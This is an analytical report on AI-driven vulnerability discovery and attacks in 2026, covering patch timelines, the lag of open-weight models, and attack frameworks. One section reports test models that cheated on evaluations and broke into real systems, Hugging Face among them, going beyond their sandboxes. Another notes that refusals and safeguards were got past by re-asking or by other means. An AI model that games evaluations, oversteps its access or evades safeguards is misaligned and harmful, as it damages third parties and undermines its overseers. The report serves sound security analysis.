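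The curl scan shows a difficulty with the first term of the inequality. A defender who has scanned a program once, even with the best model available, does not know what the next search will find. Defenders therefore have to keep searching, and each new batch of flaws starts the other delays again.

In July, curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month to rest. Stenberg judged the break a great success. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the month, but no company that depended on curl signed up for a support contract.

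The reports resumed in August. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that October's release would fix 22 flaws. One was only the third high-severity flaw since 2021, and the team moved the release forward by a few weeks because of it. This suggests that an overloaded project can still speed up its work when a flaw is serious enough.

On November 5, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects at their request sent curl 45 reported vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg praised the quality of the reports but said the service labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read a long report and write the fix. He was considering leaving the service if the findings stayed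 this trivial.

These results look very different from Anthropic's, where outside firms had confirmed 94% of findings. The firms count a bug as real even if maintainers would not consider it worth their time to fix, and the 45 reports came from a service that leaves the checking to maintainers. curl had also just raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

The Linux kernel had the same problem on a larger scale. Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer, said the kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and now got five to ten a day. He said most were correct, and that almost every day different people independently reported the same bug, which had never happened before (quoted in Willison, 2026). This was on April 3, four days before Anthropic's announcement.

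Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that AI reports had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable". He asked people who used AI to find a flaw to understand it and write a patch before reporting it, according to Tom's Hardware. That would shift some of the work from the maintainers to the people reporting flaws.

Linux releases used to fix around 500 vulnerabilities each, but the number rose to about 1,000 from version 7.0 and passed 1,500 in version 7.2, according to TechSpot (2026). The great majority were minor or affected obsolete parts of the system. The maintainers removed dozens of flaws without repairing them by deleting a batch of old drivers and all the code for ISDN, an outdated telephone technology.

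Anthropic responded to the shortage of people partly with more AI. In August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in Claude credits for securing open-source software. Credits can pay for scanning and drafting patches, but Stenberg had asked for money to hire developers. The Hacker News cites research by 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new security risks, so people still have to review them.

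### How long open-weight models took to catch up

How long defenders have before attackers get the same tools depends mainly on when open-weight models catch up, since nobody can restrict access to them. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short security tasks, from easy to expert-level, with five attempts at each. To measure how far each model trailed the best closed models, AISI found an older closed model with a similar score and counted the months between the two release dates.

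On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months. In ten runs on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI trusted this second figure less because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Its tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap was shrinking.

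AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. They were also cheap to run: one attempt at the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times.

AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Both closed models that GLM-5.2 had matched came before those jumps, so the time it took to match them is weak evidence of how long it will take to match the newer models.

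Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If closed models had stayed on the trend, they would have reached its level around November 2026, and open-weight models, trailing them by another four to seven months, would have reached it between about March and June 2027.

In July this slower timetable still looked possible. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the latest closed models. Epoch AI later put another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

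The gap then closed faster than the trend implied. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On December 8, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. Defenders therefore had a head start of about seven months at most over people with open-weight models.

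The comparison is good but incomplete, because AISI's networks test whole attacks, while Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in building exploits, where Kimi K3.1 Pro may be weaker.

Lindner predicted in April that China would have a version of Mythos within five or six months and that an open version would follow "within a year or two". He was about right about China, but the open version came sooner than he expected. In June Anthropic repeated its researchers' reasonable forecast that other companies would have similar models in six to 12 months.

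Defenders had a much shorter head start against attackers who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, as AISI's testers had done. Those attackers could use a dangerous model from late April, without waiting for an open-weight one.

### A worked example from April 7

Four months from April 7 is August 7 (122 days), and seven months is November 7 (214 days). The table below follows a similar flaw in three places. The 14 days for writing a patch is Anthropic's average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. The 35 days that the company server waits for a new version is half of curl's most recent 70-day release cycle. The 43 days for installation is the median repair time in Verizon's study of data breaches. The other figures are assumptions.

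| Days needed | Browser that updates itself | Company server | Hospital scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the flaw | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Check and report it | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| Write the patch | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Release a new version | 14 | 35 | 90 |
| Install it | 7 | 43 | 365 |
| **Total** | **72** | **152** | **529** |
| Protected from | June 18, 2026 | September 6, 2026 | September 18, 2027 |

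With a four-month head start, only the browser's users are protected in time, and the company server is fixed 30 days too late. With seven months, the server is fixed with two months to spare, but the scanner is still more than ten months late, and no plausible head start would have been long enough for it. All three fixes were too late against an attacker who got past GPT-5.5's safeguards in late April.

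Defenders also have to find the flaw early. With a seven-month head start, they have to find the one in the company server by July 8, because fixing it takes 122 days after discovery. They have until September 26 to find the one in the browser. The hospital, water and power organisations that joined Glasswing in June had at most five months of the head start left, and their equipment tends to take the longest to fix.

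The figures for the company server probably understate how long repairs take. Anthropic's two-week average can include only patched flaws, and most reported flaws were still unpatched. Verizon's figure is a median, so half of the repairs took longer. Well-staffed companies can move much faster. For example, large US banks patched some flaws within days.

A system's owner can't always install a patch, even after it has been published. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large US power company whose scanner had found an outdated copy of curl's code on its Windows machines. curl had already published fixes, but when the company asked him to update the file, he couldn't. Thousands of Windows programs include their own copy of that file, and replacing it with someone else's build is likely to crash the program that needs it. The company had to work out which program had installed the file, then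 wait for that program's maker to update it.

Hospital and factory equipment often has the same problem. It can also be hard to update because the manufacturer may have to test each change, the owner may be able to stop the machine only once a year, or the manufacturer may no longer exist. Kemba Walden, a former acting US national cyber director, wrote in *Former national cyber director* (2026) that poorly funded state and local agencies run some water and power systems, and that smaller organisations are less able to update their systems. Owners of hard-to-update equipment can still protect it by disconnecting it from the internet or limiting which machines may connect to it, which was more useful to them than any head start.

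### How a patch helps attackers

Publishing a patch starts a second race, between defenders installing it and attackers comparing it with the old code to find the flaw, as in the invented attack on the banks. Anyone who notices the length check that FreeBSD added can guess that the old version accepts messages that are too long. They then only have to work out how to exploit that, without the search that may have taken Mythos Preview thousands of attempts across a whole operating system.

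Once the patch is public, attackers can use a weaker model than the one that found the flaw, because it only has to understand a small change and write an exploit. They can then use that exploit on every machine whose owner has not installed the patch. Defenders' head start matters much less by then, and users are safe only if they install the patch before attackers have a working exploit.

The patch could temporarily put the hospital scanner in the example at greater risk. Before the patch is released, only someone who independently finds the flaw can use it. Afterwards, the flaw is much easier to find, and the scanner remains vulnerable for another year or more. The custom is to wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details of a flaw, which gives users time to update. This delay helps less with open-source software, because anyone can read the patch.

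As soon as curl announced a set of fixes, Stenberg saw what he called "an army of AI-using researchers" run them through their models, looking for similar mistakes nearby or gaps in the repair. These researchers reported what they found, but an attacker could use the same method and keep the flaws secret.

Despite this, curl's maintainers decided to handle flaws of low and medium severity in public from October 26. Anyone can now read about such a flaw and its fix up to several weeks before the fix is released. Stenberg admitted that this gives attackers slightly more time. He accepted the risk because the flaws were not serious and the team needed outside help to cope with the number of reports. The shortage of maintainers therefore left users exposed for longer, even to flaws that people had already found and understood.

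Holding back patches would not solve the problem, because a secret flaw may not stay secret for long. The Linux security list receives duplicate reports every day, which shows that several people often find the same flaw within a short time. Developers have to release patches, and users have to install them faster than they used to.

### Whether attackers gain first and defenders later

Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who writes about technology and national security, argued in *Anthropic Mythos* that the new models favour attackers for now. He thought early access would help the largest companies, while county water utilities, regional hospitals and small suppliers would "stay unpatched for years". He hoped the next generation of AI-driven defences would eventually restore a balance.

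In May, Anthropic similarly described a risky "interim period" in which people discover flaws quickly but patch them slowly. It expected developers to have much safer software eventually, because models would catch bugs before release. By June it was hoping for "a permanent advantage for defenders".

Attackers will probably benefit first, because they can use a new flaw the same day, while defenders have to wait for it to be reported and for a patch to be published and installed. In the longer run, defenders have an advantage because they can search their code before anyone else sees it. A developer who finds a flaw before release avoids nearly all of these delays.

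Blank's account is weaker on timing. He claimed that people with no expertise would be able to use these tools "within a few months" and that a defensive response would be eight times too slow after a year. The second figure assumes that attackers' abilities double every four months while defenders don't improve. But Firefox and Linux developers and the large software companies were all fixing flaws much faster than before.

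curl gives some support to the hope that defenders will catch up. Its maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, and almost all were of low or medium severity. Many of the latest reports involved odd combinations of settings that nobody was likely to use. This is what one would expect if repeated searching were using up the serious flaws. But the high-severity flaw in October turned up after more than a year of AI-assisted scanning, so they had not run out. curl is also an unusually careful project, and most software has had far less attention.

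New models may also find flaws that older ones missed. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, tested without their safeguards, had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The network had better security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. So defenders with access to the best closed models were ahead of open-weight users again, just as Kimi K3.1 Pro was catching up with the models from June.

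If open-weight models keep trailing by four to seven months, each new generation gives defenders a head start of about that length. For a browser, that is enough time to fix most of the flaws the new model finds before attackers have a comparable one. For equipment that takes more than a year to update, the next model arrives before the owner has fixed the flaws found by the last one, so the owner never catches up. Finding more flaws won't give defenders the later advantage that Anthropic and Blank hope for unless owners replace or isolate such equipment.

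## Did the predicted wave of AI attacks come?

Attackers were using AI much more by December 2026 than in April, but the sharpest rise came in the autumn, about five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the known attacks exploited familiar weaknesses faster and against more targets at once. None made large parts of the internet unusable. During testing, OpenAI's models carried out one of the year's most sophisticated break-ins, which hardly anyone in the spring debate had expected.

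### Turning the warnings into predictions

The spring warnings combined several predictions, and any of them could come true without the others:

- Attacks would become more frequent. Counts of real incidents before and after April would show this.
- Attackers would gain new methods, such as exploiting large numbers of flaws that nobody else knew about.
- People with little skill would carry out attacks that used to take experts. To check this we need to know who the attackers were, because a tool that a beginner could use may still be mostly in the hands of experts.
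- Attacks would disrupt many organisations or services at the same time.

Few of the forecasters had given a deadline, so events up to December can confirm their forecasts more easily than refute them.

### Google's discovery in May

The first evidence came on May 11, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI, the first such case it had found. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser, and it let an attacker skip the second step of a two-step login. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch. Google thought it might have stopped the attack in time. The criminals' mistakes probably also hindered them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build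 a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

Google inferred the use of AI mainly from the exploit's code, which was full of tutorial-style explanations and included a made-up severity score. This is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked for help with the code. Google was highly confident that AI had helped with both, and noted that the flaw was a logic error, which language models detect more easily than older scanning tools do. SiliconANGLE called this the first "confirmed" case, which is slightly stronger than what Google wrote.

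The exploit required a valid username and password. Elze had argued that criminals would keep using stolen passwords, and these criminals would have needed them too.

Google did not name the model, but it didn't think the criminals had used its own Gemini. They probably used another public model, since Mythos Preview was restricted and public models could already find serious flaws. If so, restricting Mythos Preview made no difference in this case.

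Google also reported that a North Korean group had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and test exploits for them. A group with suspected links to China had used two automated attack tools, HexStrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm. But attackers mostly used AI for research and troubleshooting, as other people do.

Nine days later, Reuters concluded in an analysis that fears of unfettered hacking were overstated. That was a fair description of the first six weeks after the launch, when the public record contained one disrupted plot and a lot of experimenting. But those weeks gave little indication of what would happen once attackers had better tools.

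### Warnings in June and August

On June 22 the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies issued a joint warning, which the NSA published as the *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected frontier models to transform attack and defence, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." CyberScoop took this to mean that the public would have advanced hacking capabilities within the year, despite the companies' efforts to restrict them.

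The agencies' statement is a forecast by well-informed people. It gave no figures for attacks and described no incidents, so it is not evidence that a wave had begun. The agencies asked organisations to disconnect systems that did not need to be online, patch faster, replace unsupported software, tighten access and rehearse their response to a break-in. They acknowledged that these steps "are not new, but are now urgent".

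In August, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published an open letter saying there was a "limited window" to prepare. They believed hospitals, technology firms and other companies could soon be at risk, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). Some of the companies that signed stood to gain from demand for AI-based defence, and "soon" is hard to test. But the FBI later said that attackers had started using a new AI tool against real organisations by August.

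### When the intruder was a model under test

On July 21 OpenAI identified the models that had broken into Hugging Face as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced their refusals to test how well they could attack systems, and they broke in while looking for the test's answers. OpenAI later found that they had also got into four accounts on other companies' services. It shut down the prototype, which it had never meant to release.

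The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, all running without the usual safeguards against misuse. The earliest incident was in April, the month Anthropic announced Project Glasswing.

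OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment to cheat, whereas Anthropic's had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access but were connected because of a configuration error. Anthropic therefore considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training, though one model carried on after recognising that its target was real. In August AISI reported a further case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

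None of these incidents was part of the wave of attacks that people predicted in April, because no criminal or government chose the victims. The spring debate was mostly about who should be allowed to use the models, and neither Glasswing nor Trusted Access for Cyber was designed to contain a model while its developer was testing it.

There had been earlier signs of this problem that the public had not heard about. XBOW said in July that about seven months earlier, one of its agents had broken into a system and stolen credentials after the company forgot to turn on its safeguards for a lab test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* also cites AISI's finding that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told his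 staff to remember the Hugging Face break-in as "the first true AI safety incident".

The incidents do help answer one question from the spring, whether skill in tests would carry over to real systems. Isaac Evans of Semgrep had said in May that nobody knew. OpenAI's models used previously unknown flaws against Hugging Face, which had a working security team, unlike AISI's early simulated networks. That is strong evidence that the skill does carry over, although Hugging Face noticed the intruders and stopped them. Anthropic's models used only basic techniques, yet neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had noticed anything. An intruder's success evidently depends at least as much on the victim's defences as on the model.

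It is harder to say what the incidents implied about criminals. Anthropic said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did, and OpenAI's models had spent a great deal of computing power on getting out. But open-weight models have no safeguards that their users cannot remove. Alex Stamos, chief product officer of the AI security company Corridor, said that "lots and lots of hacking groups" would have this level of capability "in a matter of months", according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*

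### ARTEX and the autumn campaigns

Many of the autumn attacks used ARTEX, a free penetration-testing program that came out in July. The operator gives it a goal, and a language model divides the goal into steps, runs the necessary tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. It can work on many targets at once. In the campaigns documented by investigators, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

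The FBI traced malicious use of ARTEX to at least August. The developer removed the program from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8, after reports of abuse, but could do little to stop its spread because other people had already copied it and a commercial version was on sale. A search of web records from June to late November found 8,427 ARTEX control pages exposed to the internet, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. Some of those belonged to researchers and authorised testers.

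Investigators have tied ARTEX to several campaigns:

- Criminals took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to the FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026).
- Microsoft said that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX in an attack on the customers of ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT firms. Its agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' cloud systems.
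- CrowdStrike said that Vapor Panda, a group based in China, used it in October against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries.
- The European Commission suffered a break-in in October that reportedly involved ARTEX, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

The use of AI is well established in the first three cases. The Commission's is less certain.

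In several of the ConnectWise attacks, Storm-0940 went from choosing an organisation to having privileged access in under three hours. Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon had said in May that ransomware attacks already took less than an hour without much help from AI, so the number of targets is more striking than the speed. An agent can work on 2,250 cloud systems in parallel, which a human team could not easily do.

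Counting targets exaggerates the damage, though. Vapor Panda planted malware at nine organisations, fewer than one in twenty of those it attacked. Nine break-ins from one campaign may still be plenty for a spy agency, and each failed attempt takes few of the attacker's resources.

The South Korean case is the closest to what worried finance ministries in the spring. The attackers stole data for money, and the FBI did not describe any interruption to payments. Computer scientist Peter Bentley had expected something of this kind, telling Science Focus that most attackers would rather make money than crash the internet.

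### Official warnings in November and December

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, said on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed the spread of attack frameworks, and also cheap open models and resellers who illegally sell access to commercial ones. The frameworks were faster and more thorough than people working without them, learned from failure immediately and cost little to run.

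Martin reported that the NCSC also said "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". An agent can now find in minutes a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between programs that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks were noisy, so they were fairly easy to detect, though the agency warned that later frameworks might be stealthier. It said good security practice would have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen.

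The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in early December that it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving attack frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It named five frameworks, including HexStrike, which Google had seen in use in May. Like the NCSC, CISA found that the frameworks had changed the speed of attacks and the number of targets, but not the techniques.

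On December 5 the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to all such tools. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes "a broader shift" towards "largely automated cyberattacks". The Trump administration has ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", so the title does not mean that the FBI had found anything beyond ordinary models. The bureau said campaigns had been under way worldwide since at least October in several sectors, including government and law enforcement.

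The FBI found that attackers combine several small configuration mistakes until they have an administrator's control, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). Banks and their supervisors had worried about this kind of attack in the spring, and the autumn attackers carried it out using bad settings and much weaker models. This makes Frank Elderson's advice that euro area banks fix even minor flaws right away look sensible. The FBI also wanted companies to let software cut off stolen accounts and isolate infected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards.

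### How large the rise was

Officials in several countries agreed that attacks had increased, but hardly anyone published a number. The NCSC didn't say how large the "marked rise" it reported was. CISA didn't define "numerous" or separate attempts from break-ins, and the FBI named no victims. All three had also begun looking for AI frameworks, which leave obvious traces. For example, requests from ARTEX sometimes include its name. So investigators may have recognised AI in a larger share of attacks than they would have a year earlier.

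The best figures come from Japan. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, which is roughly eight times the daily rate. Many of these breaches are thought to have involved AI, but the regulator counts unauthorised access of every kind, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports. The increase is too large to be ordinary variation, but we can't tell from these figures how much of it AI caused.

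On November 3, three weeks before the NCSC announced the rise, its chief executive, Richard Horne, sounded less certain, warning of "the real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Officials said then that companies were finding and fixing far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

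The NCSC's two statements are compatible. The sharp rise in newly found software flaws had not led to a similar rise in attacks using them. Attackers had become more active, but they were looking for exposed passwords, bad settings and unpatched known flaws. Most of the spring forecasts, by contrast, assumed that new zero-days would drive the attacks.

### The PHP flaws of October 21

The closest event to the broken-internet scenario came in October. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On October 21, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would have exploits ready before website owners could install the fixes. TechTarget's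 *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

Five days later, attackers had successfully exploited decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. It is not established whether AI, which helped find the flaws, was also used in the attacks on the decoys.

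In April, Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla had worried about this sort of shared component. The case supports his concern about how much of the web can depend on one piece of code, but the main reason people couldn't use the affected websites was their owners' caution.

The case also supports AI-assisted defence. Researchers reported both flaws to the developers, who had fixes ready before any known mass attack. An attacker who had found them first could have used them quietly for months. Emergency patches may not always arrive in time, though, because very few flaws get the attention of so many people at once.

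### Outages that were not attacks

In November, widespread failures hit Microsoft platforms and systems at several US agencies, including the National Security Agency. Officials attributed most of the failures to technical problems, although the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident, according to Skinner (2026) in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. An attack was easy to suspect because warnings about AI were in the news.

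*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reported that, according to the NCSC, some of the AI-assisted attacks the agency had seen caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold. The NCSC did not say how long the downtime lasted or how many people it affected. By early December there was no public evidence of an AI-driven attack with effects on the scale of CrowdStrike's faulty 2024 update. Some caution is still warranted, because intruders who gained a foothold may not have acted yet.

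### Which models were involved

Whether restricted access helped depends partly on which models the attackers used. Investigators have generally been able to identify the frameworks but not the models running them.

| Event | Models | Did restricted access matter? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminals' zero-day, May | Unnamed; Google doubted it was Gemini | Probably not |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype | No, the developer was testing its own models |
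| Anthropic's three incidents | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | No, for the same reason |
| ARTEX campaigns, August onwards | Mostly unidentified; the NCSC points to open models and resold access in attacks of this kind | Not for open models; vetting might catch some resold accounts |
| PHP flaws, October | OpenAI and Google models, used by researchers | Glasswing did not; OpenAI's programme may have |

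No public evidence connects Mythos Preview to any criminal or state attack. The forum members who gained access to it in April reportedly did not use it for hacking. The autumn attackers carried out their attacks without it.

The rise that the NCSC reported began in September, two months before anyone could download an open model that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. So the autumn attacks probably came from people who combined older or weaker models with a good harness. Stanislav Fort argued that the system matters more than the model for finding flaws, and ARTEX suggests that the same is true for breaking in through familiar weaknesses.

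Supporters of restricted access can argue that these dates show it worked, because attackers spent the summer and autumn without a model that could reliably build new exploits. Critics can reply that attackers did not need one. The evidence fits both readings, and there is no way to know what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been on general release in 2026. A better test would be whether attacks with new zero-days become common now that a comparable open model exists, but a few weeks of data are too little to judge.

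Resold access is a different problem. A reseller opens accounts with an AI company and lets other people send prompts through them, so the company doesn't know who is using its models. Google had already described this trade in May, including the use of free trials and automated sign-ups. Identity checks like those OpenAI uses for its permissive models should make reselling harder, but they don't protect the ordinary models that anyone can sign up for.

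### How the spring forecasts turned out

The people who predicted more attacks were right. Mike Sentonas of CrowdStrike was also close on timing, since the surge he warned of in May came within about four months. His colleague Adam Meyers predicted "an absolute bloodbath", but the known campaigns fall well short of that.

Forecasts of new methods were less accurate, at least for human attackers. Google's case in May was an example of what people had feared, but British and American officials said in the autumn that attackers were using old techniques. *NCSC's The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency's annual review, likewise predicted that AI would make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. The only clearly new kind of attack was the break-in by OpenAI's models, which no attacker had ordered.

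The evidence on unskilled attackers is mixed. The FBI said that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once, and a tool that plans its own steps surely makes attacks easier for beginners. But groups linked to China that already had skilled staff ran two of the best-documented campaigns. Little is publicly known about the skill of the criminals in South Korea. Unskilled attackers are also less likely to be investigated in detail than a state-aligned group that targets foreign ministries, so there may be more of them than have been documented.

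The predicted widespread disruption had not happened by early December. The closest thing to it was in October, when some websites restricted access, for a few days at most on the evidence so far.

The sceptics were right about how attackers would get in. Justin Elze of TrustedSec had told companies to concentrate on basic precautions, and the NCSC found that these would stop nearly all the attacks.

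The alarm may still have been justified. Security measures protect only the organisations that take them, and Verizon's study had shown that many were slow to fix even well-known flaws. Those organisations were already exposed before 2026, but many escaped because attackers had limited time and preferred richer targets. Frameworks like ARTEX let attackers try everyone with little effort, so leaving flaws unfixed has become more dangerous.

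Good security practice has also become more demanding. On December 1, after two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". It told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Organisations in Verizon's study had typically taken weeks to fix vulnerabilities.
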